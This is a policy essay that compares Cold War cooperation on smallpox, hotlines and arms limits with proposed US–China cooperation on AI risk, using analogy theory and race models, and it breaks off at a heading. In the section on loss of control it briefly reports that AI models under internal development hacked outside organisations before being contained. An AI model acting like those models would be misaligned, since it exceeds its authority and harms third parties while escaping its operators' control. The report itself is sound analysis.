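# Cold War Cooperation on Shared Dangers and US–China Cooperation on AI Risk: Where the Comparison Holds and Where It Fails

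## What did the Cold War rivals cooperate on, and what is proposed for AI?

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s until 1991. Both countries built thousands of nuclear weapons and backed opposing sides in wars around the world. They also cooperated on some dangers they shared, including polio, smallpox, air pollution and accidental nuclear war. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now often cite that record when they urge the United States and China to cooperate on the risks of advanced AI. They argue that because rivals cooperated on earlier dangers, the United States and China can do so on this one.

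Shared dangers are threats that would harm both rivals and that neither can fully remove alone. The Cold War rivals responded to them in three ways, some of which demanded much more of them than others. In some cases they worked together against an external hazard, meaning a danger such as a virus that neither side wants or profits from. In others, one side gave its rival information, equipment or a warning that made an accident less likely, or less likely to end in war. The most demanding response was mutual restraint, in which each side gives up or limits something it values because the other does the same.

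### Joint work against an external hazard

In early 1956 the Soviet virologist Mikhail Chumakov brought a medical delegation to the United States, where they visited Albert Sabin's laboratory in Cincinnati. Sabin was working on a polio vaccine made from live but weakened virus. *Between East and West* (Vargha 2014) describes the decade of exchange that followed, in which scientists, specimens and vials of vaccine crossed the Iron Curtain in both directions. Sabin contributed three weakened strains of the virus. The Soviets produced the vaccine on an industrial scale and gave it to millions of schoolchildren, according to *Global Vaccinations*. *Vaccine Diplomacy* reports that the trials included 10 million Soviet children and that 100 million people under the age of 20 eventually received the vaccine. The State Department and the FBI approved the exchange even though the Department of Defense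 warned that the materials and research could help someone make biological weapons.

Smallpox eradication was a larger undertaking. The United States paid for much of the World Health Organization's campaign and the Soviet Union supplied most of the vaccine. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the organisation certified eradication in 1980. The Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Smallpox Eradication* that the Cold War at first kept the two countries from collaborating on the disease but later became a reason to collaborate, since both governments wanted to end imported cases at home and display their strengths abroad.

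At a summit in Moscow in May 1972, the two governments signed agreements on the environment, health and space. The environment agreement, which appears in full in EPA's *U.S. and U.S.S.R. Sign Environmental Cooperation Treaty* (1972), covers eleven areas, from air pollution to earthquake prediction. Each side agreed to exchange scientists and research results and to send officials to a joint committee that would normally meet once a year. Neither promised to cut emissions. Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1972) summarised the other two agreements for President Nixon. Under the health agreement, researchers would start with cancer, heart disease and environmental health. Under the space agreement, engineers would make American and Soviet docking systems compatible to allow joint missions and rescues. Each country would also provide a spacecraft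 for a joint flight, which took place in 1975. The space agreement is the least clear example of cooperation on a shared danger because, apart from rescuing crews, the two governments were working together on something they both wanted to do.

Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the 1972 agreements were "not politically significant", although they would show that the two countries had some interests in common.

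### Help with a rival's safety

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how slowly messages moved between the two governments. Ruhl (2024) recounts in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a runner, who took them to the Western Union office. The Soviet Union had proposed better communications that July, but only as part of a plan for general disarmament. In December American negotiators proposed a direct link that could be adopted separately from disarmament, and on 20 June 1963 both governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the hotline.

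The hotline was a teleprinter circuit that ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The Soviet Union gave the United States four sets of Russian-language terminals in exchange for four English-language sets, without payment, and bought American encoding machines for its end of the line. Each country paid to lease the stretch nearest to it, and they split the cost of the stretch between London and Helsinki. Kennedy (1963) presented the link as a first step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation, and neither side gave up any weapons for it. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, the United States used the line to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. A 1971 agreement extended this idea to accidents with nuclear weapons and to advance warning of planned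 missile launches.

In the early 1960s the United States also gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent the use of a nuclear weapon without a code. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite this as a case in which the leader in a technology shares it without requiring anything in return, because the leader benefits too.

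After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, both rivals signed two further agreements that September and took on the same duties. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state to report the time, place and nature of an accident whose radioactive release could matter for another country's safety. This duty covers a defined list of facilities and activities, and reporting other nuclear accidents is optional. The agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires states to declare which experts, equipment and materials they could send, but lets each state decide whether to help when asked.

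### Mutual restraint

The Moscow summit of 1972 also produced the best-known examples of restraint. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side's defences against missiles, and the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT I) capped their launchers for long-range missiles. Both governments wanted these weapons, and each accepted limits because the other did. On a smaller scale, both navies accepted limits on harassment and simulated attacks in an agreement on incidents at sea. Exact terms matter more when each side is giving something up. In the talks on that agreement, Soviet negotiators asked for precise minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the Americans preferred a general duty of caution.

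The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution is harder to classify, because its monitoring was joint work against pollution but its cuts were mutual restraint. The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and other European states agreed to exchange data on pollution that drifts across borders and to reduce it gradually, at first without numerical targets. Sulphur in the air resembles an external hazard in that nobody wants it, but it comes from power stations and factories that every signatory valued, so a government that cuts it has to impose costs on its own industry.

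### Which cooperation do writers on AI have in mind?

People who cite "Cold War cooperation" in support of an AI agreement often mean different things by it. In the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), the centre's director, Thomas Greminger, lists the thinning of the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation as threats that states with opposed world views have tackled together. His list includes both viruses that no government wanted to keep and weapons that several governments wanted very much. ITIF, an American technology think tank, points to US–Soviet work on nuclear safety. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* cites the ABM Treaty and SALT I.

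Some proposals for AI differ from the Cold War precedents cited for them. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite joint work on techniques for verifying arms control, such as satellite monitoring and on-site inspection. They recommend that American and Chinese experts exchange ways of testing AI models. The Cold War work served treaties that limited weapons, but the proposed exchange would not limit anything. They concede that the cases are "not completely analogous". The Cold War vaccine trials happened and mattered, but they don't show that rivals will limit a technology they are competing to build.

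### AI in the United States and China

Developers train an AI model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights", until it performs well on large amounts of text and other data. A frontier model is among the most generally capable models at a given time. Training and running one takes a great deal of compute, meaning specialised chips and computing time. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China.

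Most leading American developers keep their models' weights private and let customers use the models over the internet, so the company can block requests or withdraw a model altogether. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when the US government restricted foreign access to its new Claude Fable 5 model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run or alter the model. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) notes that users can alter such a model without the developer's knowledge, which makes it hard to keep the original safeguards in place.

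In late 2026 American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the most capable models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are some months behind, but they lead in open-weight models, which make up almost all of China's AI releases. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley at how close Chinese open-weight models had come after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. US officials accuse Chinese firms of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. Chinese officials see US chip controls as an attempt to hold their country back.

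### Three dangers that both countries face

Officials of both countries have found misuse by non-state actors the easiest danger to discuss. Terrorists or criminals might use a model to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Official interest grew after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. An attack on one country could also hurt the other. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a warning that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects on the scale of the COVID pandemic.

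Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under internal development had hacked outside organisations. The companies contained these incidents, so the incidents were warnings of a loss of control more than full examples of one. The Center for American Progress paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) treats them as evidence that capabilities may be advancing faster than developers' safeguards. It also suggests that Chinese leaders worry less about their own laboratories than about an American one that rushes out a model under pressure from competitors and investors.

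Accidental military escalation could begin with a much simpler failure. Ruhl imagines an American autonomous vehicle malfunctioning in the South China Sea and Chinese forces mistaking its movements for an attack. Xiao adds false warnings and unintended cyber operations as other possible causes, and points out that governments that distrust each other might have little time or information to tell a fault from a hostile act. Accidental escalation is the closest of the three dangers to the one the hotline was built for.

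### What people propose for AI

Most current proposals are ways to help a rival with safety. The simplest is to alert the other side when something goes wrong. Ruhl suggests either a dedicated AI hotline or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on the two existing US–China lines, one from 1998 and a military one from 2008. He also proposes that each side give notice of major training runs and new military systems that use AI, which would reveal more than an accident report does. The Center for American Progress wants an "AI red phone", and Xiao would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026).

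An exchange of testing methods belongs in the same group. MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings where technical experts compare how they test models before release, including by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Each government would then act on what it learned for its own reasons, with no bargain between them. When the tests concern terrorists who want a biological weapon, the exchange also comes close to joint work against an external hazard. Xiao's proposal for cooperation against criminal groups and AI-enabled fraud does too. Her proposed "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities would become mutual restraint if they also applied to the two governments.

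Joint safety research covers a wider range. ITIF recommends it alongside incident reporting and shared red-team tests. The Center for American Progress asks both countries to publish their latest work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and on methods of controlling them. Publishing this work would help a rival with safety, much as the PAL designs did. Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of technical work and find two less risky for rivals to share. One is common protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents. The other is methods for verifying claims about AI systems, such as how much compute a developer used. Verification research doesn't impose limits itself, but governments would need its results before they could trust each other to keep to a limit.

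Limits on AI development would amount to full mutual restraint. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has called for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, more modestly, American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both ideas too ambitious for the present talks. The Center for American Progress wants the governments to go beyond exchanging methods and discuss "pacing the frontier", which means moderating the speed of AI development so that safety work can keep up. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause on 8 September 2026, raising an objection that any plan for mutual restraint has to answer: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

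## When does a difference between two cases defeat a historical comparison?

AI differs from smallpox and nuclear missiles in many ways, but most of these differences don't affect whether the United States and China can cooperate. To find the ones that do, it helps to write out in full the argument from precedent, which is the inference from Cold War cooperation to cooperation on AI.

### The premises of the argument

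1. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on danger X.
2. They did so because certain conditions held (C1, C2 and so on up to Cn).
3. Those conditions also hold for the United States, China and AI.
4. So the United States and China can feasibly cooperate on AI risk.

Writers on AI often argue from Cold War cooperation to US–China cooperation without stating the premises that connect the two. In The National Interest, Anthony De Luca-Baratta cites the arms agreements of 1972 and concludes that "there is no reason" the United States and China cannot cooperate on AI safety research. He makes a better argument from a less famous precedent, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre that the superpowers founded in the same year. Some officials feared espionage there, but it never became a major problem because the researchers did no secret work. Most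 alignment research is public too, he argues, so there would be little to steal from a joint AI safety institute. This argument is better because he identifies a condition that made the earlier cooperation work and gives a reason to think it holds for AI, which a critic can then check.

CSIS attributes the cooperation on smallpox to three conditions: the World Health Organization (WHO) gave the two governments a forum, eradication served each one's own interests, and both mostly let the health experts work without interference. The evidence for self-interest is the most concrete. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936, but hundreds of cases a year still came in from neighbouring countries. The United States was spending $15–20 million a year on controlling smallpox, using a vaccine that could have severe side effects. It eventually spent $32 million on the global campaign,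 roughly two years of its spending on control.

Philosophers use the term "disanalogy" for a difference that weakens an inference from one case to another. A difference weakens the argument from precedent only if it removes a condition that helped cause the Cold War cooperation.

### How philosophers judge analogies

Philosophers call the familiar case the source and the new case the target. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains, John Maynard Keynes named the known likenesses between them the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. Features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target make up the neutral analogy. The philosopher Mary Hesse later set out analogies in a table with a column for each case. For smallpox and AI it might begin like this:

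| Smallpox (source) | AI risk (target) | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Two rival powers | Two rival powers | Positive |
| The danger crosses borders | The danger crosses borders | Positive |
| The danger is a virus | The danger comes from software | Negative |
| Neither government wanted the virus to circulate | Both governments want advanced AI | Negative |
| Governments left experts to settle problems quietly | Not yet clear | Neutral |
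| The rivals cooperated | Can the rivals cooperate? | The conclusion at issue |

More matching rows in the table don't always make a stronger argument, because a similarity can count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the ancient planet was probably the better home for life, because cold makes life harder to sustain. The rivalry in the table's top row is a similar case. Writers on AI stress that both pairs of countries were rivals, but rivalry was mostly an obstacle that cooperation had to overcome, even if the wish to outshine the other side helped the smallpox campaign.

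Hesse required a causal link between the properties of the source, so some other feature of the Cold War case must explain why the rivals cooperated. She also ruled out an analogy if the target lacks an essential property of the source. For instance, physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, and she thought the comparison became unacceptable once they learned that the total amount of heat, unlike the fluid, can change.

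In Paul Bartha's 2010 development of Hesse's approach, what counts as essential depends on the conclusion that someone wants to draw. The advocate must first state how the source's known features are connected to the outcome, a connection Bartha calls the prior association. There must then be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no "critical disanalogy" between the two. In the argument from precedent, premise 2 states the prior association, and a critical disanalogy is a difference that makes premise 3 false.

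In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that sound and water waves travel through a medium, so they supposed that light must too, and called its medium the ether. Advice to beware of weak analogies would hardly have helped them, because this one looked strong until they learned more about light. Norton's objection also applies to history. Bartha's account shows where to look, but only evidence about the 1960s can establish why the superpowers cooperated on smallpox.

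### Two differences put through the test

AI is software and smallpox is a virus, but that difference is trivial for this comparison. If smallpox had been a computer worm that kept crippling hospitals around the world, and both governments had wanted it gone, each would still have had outbreaks to stop, money to save and prestige to win. An international body could still have brought their experts together. All the conditions that CSIS lists would therefore still have held.

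The same difference matters more if the precedent is an arms treaty, because each side then has to check what the other is doing. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She reports that critics of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency commonly object that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material.

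The other difference is that nobody wanted smallpox to go on circulating. Suppose instead that factories and armies had depended on the virus, and that the country with the most of it had expected to lead the world. The Soviet Union would still have suffered imported cases, but eradication would have required it to give up something it valued and trust the United States to do the same. Self-interest, which CSIS counts among the causes of the campaign, would have given it reasons to oppose eradication as well as to support it. This difference therefore defeats smallpox as a precedent for limiting AI development. It does less to weaken the precedent for stopping terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen, since neither the United States nor China wants that attack.

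### How leaders use analogies

Khong (1992) argues in *Analogies at War* that leaders use historical analogies to process information and reach decisions, as well as to justify decisions they have already made. He studied the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965, when officials had in mind the Korean War, the Munich agreement of 1938 and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. An official who saw Vietnam as another Munich had a reason to fight, while one who saw it as another Dien Bien Phu had a reason to stay out. Similarly, an official who compares AI risk to smallpox will probably look for a joint project, and one who compares it to SALT I will probably look for limits and ways to check them.

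*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato 2024) describes a method that the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed in 1986. Before discussing what to do, officials should list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone offers an analogy, they should list likenesses and differences, and May advised further discussion unless they could find at least three of each. Donato's example of good practice is the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade him against the strike, and dropped less useful parallels with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade.

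Listing differences slows people down, but it doesn't show which ones matter. An official could satisfy May's rule by noting that AI is software, that it is newer than nuclear weapons, and that China is not the Soviet Union, without addressing any condition that mattered. Bartha's account adds the missing step of asking which cause, if any, each difference removes.

### The cases that nobody cites

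Neustadt and May also advised officials to ask what new evidence would change a presumption. For the argument from precedent, the most useful evidence would be a case where the same conditions held but the rivals did not cooperate, and lists of Cold War successes contain no such cases.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly this kind of selection can mislead. Many scholars had noticed that governments in fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore tightly controlled workers, and had concluded that repressing labour helps economies grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth per person between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, the scores accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across a much larger sample of developing countries, they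 accounted for 7 per cent, and the relationship was slightly negative. Geddes explains that someone who studies only successes learns what they have in common but not whether the failures had it too.

The CSIS study is open to the same criticism, because it belongs to a project that deliberately picks cases in which rivals cooperated. But its history of smallpox partly makes up for this by including a period when cooperation was weak. WHO members accepted the Soviet plan for eradication in 1958, when the disease was killing two million people a year. The United States at first gave the plan little support, because it saw a Soviet initiative that might compete with its own malaria campaign. It took the lead in 1967, after its foreign policy goals had shifted. The shared danger and the existing forum were not enough to win strong American support until Washington also saw a gain for itself.

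COVID-19 is a more recent case. In *The US cooperated with the Soviets on smallpox*, Haynes and Li used the smallpox precedent to urge the United States and China to distribute vaccines in developing countries. The danger was again a virus, and the WHO still existed. But the United States accused the WHO of being too "China-centric" and stopped funding it for a time, according to CSIS.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) finds that states have very rarely agreed to limit their weapons. The paper attributes this mainly to the problem of monitoring, which has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying but not so much that it threatens the state's security. The ABM Treaty and SALT I were therefore unusual, and anyone who cites them as precedents for AI needs to explain what made them possible.

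Pessimists can also pick cases that support their view. CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* cites Soviet and Chinese behaviour in past talks as a reason for caution. China, for example, used to propose thresholds for conventional arms that covered American weapons but not its own. Both camps can correct for this by comparing successes with failures, as *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* does for 22 cases since the First World War. Hatz describes a 2024 study by Ding that covers both successful and failed American attempts to cooperate on nuclear safety with Moscow and Beijing. Ding found that the more complex the technology, the more trust the two sides needed, because each risked exposing sensitive information.

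How much the missing cases matter depends on the claim. Collier and Mahoney observe in *Insights and Pitfalls* that disputes about selection bias often get stuck on what outcome a study is explaining and which cases belong in the comparison. A single success refutes the claim that rivals never cooperate. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) uses Cold War history in roughly this way, as evidence that cooperation can coexist with strategic rivalry. Estimating how likely cooperation is, or explaining what causes it, requires looking at the failures as well.

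### What a disanalogy can establish

If a difference removes a condition that mattered to Cold War cooperation, cooperation on AI may be impossible, it may need a different form, or the argument for it may only need a different precedent.

It is very hard to prove that cooperation on AI is impossible by pointing to a difference from a past case. A condition that helped bring about cooperation in one case may not be necessary in every case. It helped that nobody wanted smallpox, but the superpowers also agreed in 1972 to limit missiles, which both of them wanted. A critic would have to identify a condition that rivals cannot cooperate without and show that it is missing for AI.

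A difference between two cases is often a reason to change the form of cooperation. Hatz describes researchers who doubt that inspectors could monitor AI software and focus instead on the chips that run it, which are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. These researchers apply the nuclear idea of controlling an essential input to chips.

Sometimes a difference shows only that the advocate picked the wrong precedent. If both countries want advanced AI, the 1972 arms agreements are better evidence about limits on it than smallpox eradication is. But that comparison has its own conditions, including the monitoring that Coe and Vaynman identify as the main obstacle.

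Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ a great deal, partly because failures are instructive. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. China might well reject an AI agreement for the same reason. This is a good argument for studying nuclear history, but lessons from failures are not evidence that cooperation is feasible.

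Four differences between AI and the Cold War dangers might each remove a condition the earlier cooperation depended on. First, the danger from AI may be inseparable from a technology both countries want, whereas the superpowers could eradicate smallpox without giving up anything they valued. Second, research that makes AI safer can also make it more capable, so a country that shares its methods may strengthen its rival. Third, private companies build the leading AI models, and governments may be unable to make promises on their behalf. Fourth, experts and officials disagree about how large the danger from AI is, while nobody doubted that smallpox killed people.

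## Is AI risk an outside threat, or must each side restrain itself?

The Cold War superpowers could eradicate smallpox without limiting a technology they wanted, but the United States and China would have to limit one to slow the development of AI. Cooperation against an external hazard and mutual restraint tend to fail for different reasons, which simple game theory can identify.

### How the superpowers eradicated smallpox

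In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, came to Minneapolis for the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting that governs the WHO. His delegation was the first the Soviet Union had sent in the organisation's ten-year history. The historian Erez Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* describes how Zhdanov quoted Thomas Jefferson on the end of smallpox, then proposed eradicating the disease within a decade by vaccinating everyone in the countries where it still circulated. The Soviet Union offered 25 million doses a year of freeze-dried vaccine, which would keep in hot countries without refrigeration.

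The assembly endorsed the goal but gave it almost no money. For several years the programme had an annual budget of $100,000 to $200,000, one medical officer in Geneva and four field staff. Meanwhile the American-backed campaign against malaria was failing, partly because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide DDT. Smallpox began to look like a better target because it spread only between people, it caused a visible rash, and doctors already had a good vaccine.

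President Johnson also wanted to show goodwill towards poorer countries while the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation there. On 18 May 1965 he announced that the United States would work with other countries to end smallpox by 1975. Manela notes that officials defended such health programmes at home as a way to fight communism.

The WHO began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967. By then, according to Miller, Barrett and Henderson's *Control and Eradication*, the disease persisted in the Indian subcontinent, Indonesia, Brazil and most of sub-Saharan Africa. An American, Donald Henderson, ran the campaign, and the United States provided more than 100 technical staff. The campaign needed over two billion doses of vaccine, and CSIS credits the Soviet Union with supplying 1.4 billion between 1958 and 1979. When some Soviet batches proved ineffective, Henderson settled the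 matter privately with his Soviet counterparts. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the work of analysing field specimens.

The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, according to the Center for Global Development. The countries where smallpox was endemic paid $200 million and international donors paid $98 million. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The United States now recovers its contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it.

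The economist Scott Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, explains why one infected country could undo every other country's work. If one patient would infect R₀ other people in a population with no immunity, the disease dies out once a share of 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune. For polio, with an R₀ of about 6, that share is 83 per cent. Eradication requires every country to reach the threshold, so the result depends on whichever country vaccinates least, which economists call a weakest-link problem. Botswana, for example, eliminated smallpox, but the disease then returned from South Africa.

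Each superpower therefore had a reason to help countries that could not manage alone. But in Barrett's model, a country's own reasons to finish eliminating smallpox can weaken as its neighbours succeed, because it then imports fewer infections. Money was also a constant problem. A budget of just $50,000 for each country that needed a programme passed by a margin of two votes, and for the first seven years cash donations totalled less than $200,000 a year. Yet Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the global benefits at more than 400 times the costs.

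The campaign nearly failed because governments were slow to pay and doubted that eradication would work. They did not have to worry that vaccinating people would make them fall behind a rival.

### One number separates the two problems

Game theorists analyse such choices by listing what each side gets from every combination of decisions. In the tables below, Country A chooses a row and Country B chooses a column. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

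The first table shows an assurance game:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and only 2 by defecting, so it has no reason to cheat. But if A expects B to defect, it does better to defect too and get 1 instead of 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Both countries prefer mutual cooperation, and each needs only confidence that the other will do its part.

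The second table shows a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that a country that defects while the other cooperates now gets 4 instead of 2. Each country now does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Confidence in the other side no longer solves the problem, because a country that is sure its rival will cooperate has even more to gain by defecting.

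Smallpox eradication was closer to the first game. A superpower that stopped contributing would have saved some money but risked leaving the virus in circulation. Missile limits were closer to the second, because a country that kept building after its rival stopped could have gained a military advantage.

The political scientists Arthur Stein and Duncan Snidal examined this difference in the 1980s. Stein separated problems of coordination, where an agreement enforces itself once both sides reach it, from problems of collaboration, where each side is tempted to break it. Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) objected to the habit of treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. Coordination can still involve conflict. Two countries may both want a common technical standard while each prefers its own, but once they settle on one, neither gains by abandoning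 it.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon gives action against a common threat as an example of the easier kind of cooperation problem. He reports that scholars of the period thought cooperation was harder in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, which they also thought were more common in international politics.

### A worked example for AI

Suppose the United States and China can each restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain it, each gets 50. If only one races, it takes a lead worth 100, unless racing ends in disaster, which happens with probability p and leaves both with 0. A country that falls behind also gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

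If the rival restrains itself, racing is then worth 100 × (1 − p) on average, while restraint is worth 50. Racing is therefore the better choice when p is below one half. The table shows the average payoffs for a lower and a higher value of p.

| What the countries do | p = 20% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only one races | 80 for the racer, 0 for the other | 40 for the racer, 0 for the other |
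| Both race | 40 each | 20 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma at 20 per cent and an assurance game at 60 per cent, so the same technology can pose either problem, depending on how dangerous the two governments think racing is. They may disagree about the danger. Even at 60 per cent, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, since it gets 20 instead of 0.

The threshold of one half depends on the numbers chosen, and other reasonable numbers change it a lot. If a sole lead were worth 200, racing alone would be the better choice until p reached 75 per cent. The example also treats a disaster as no worse than losing the race, which is hard to accept if the disaster could kill most people. If a disaster were worth −900 instead of 0, racing alone would stop being the better choice at a p of 5 per cent.

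The model also simplifies the race itself. It assumes that the countries start out equal and choose once, at the same moment. It also assumes that restraint carries no risk and that a second racer doesn't make a disaster more likely. Real governments can also choose how careful to be, instead of picking between a full race and full restraint.

### What models of technology races add

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses its own safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins.

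Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, neither knows its own capability or the other's, and their capabilities can vary by as much as their safety levels. Each team takes so few precautions that the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls to one half, the risk disappears, because winning is no longer worth the danger. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects.

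They also found that, in the same two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two-thirds if the teams learn how capable they are. In their model, however, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Countries that learn they are far apart then compete less, while those that learn they are close take less care over safety. Letting each country see the other's capability lowers the overall risk unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Ruhl's proposal that the two governments give notice of major training runs would therefore probably help if luck could still decide the race, but might do harm if a few weeks' lead were enough to win it.

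A country's position in the race also affects how much risk it will take. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a country that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A highly hostile country that is closer behind is willing to use it anyway. China, whose developers are some months behind, could fit the second description if its leaders see American dominance as a serious threat. The paper also finds that countries can partly or wholly offset safety improvements by deploying technology they would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

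Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study when restraint can last. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In their model, the country that develops it first gets A and the other gets B. If either country speeds up its work by neglecting safety, both pay a cost c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. Speeding up against a cautious rival therefore brings an expected gain of

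(0.5 − x)(A − B).

If that gain is larger than the shared cost, c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they face a coordination problem in which mutual caution and a race are both stable. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter, mutual caution becomes stable once c exceeds 20.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until one of them develops AGI. Cooperation is then easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, because a country that cheats has more to lose. Each country must still be able to detect cheating, or the threat of retaliation won't deter it.

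One country may be willing to pause before the other is. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) compare a leader with a laggard in a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and vary how bad each country thinks a catastrophe would be. If both think it bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If both think it somewhat less bad, they would pause together, but each fears that the other will cheat. In some cases the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Racing is hardest to avoid when the countries are almost level.

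Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. He argues that once a race is under way, a catastrophe that would hit both countries equally deters neither of them, however large it is. In his worked example, a country whose rival is already racing gets 50 × (1 − p) by racing and 0 by holding back, where p is the probability of catastrophe. Racing is better unless catastrophe is certain, because holding back does not protect the country from a disaster its rival causes.

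Tan's disagreement with Abraham and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they ask whether two countries could agree not to start a race, while Tan assumes the rival is already racing. Treasury secretary Bessent reasoned as Tan does when he ruled out a pause because China would not pause. But Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If coming second were tolerable, and joining the race made a disaster more likely, a country might hold back even while its rival raced.

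These models show that fear of a shared disaster is not enough to make governments cooperate. Each government must also expect the other to hold back, and must not value a lead so highly that it would take the risk anyway. None of the models measures what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe.

### Why each side cares what the other gains
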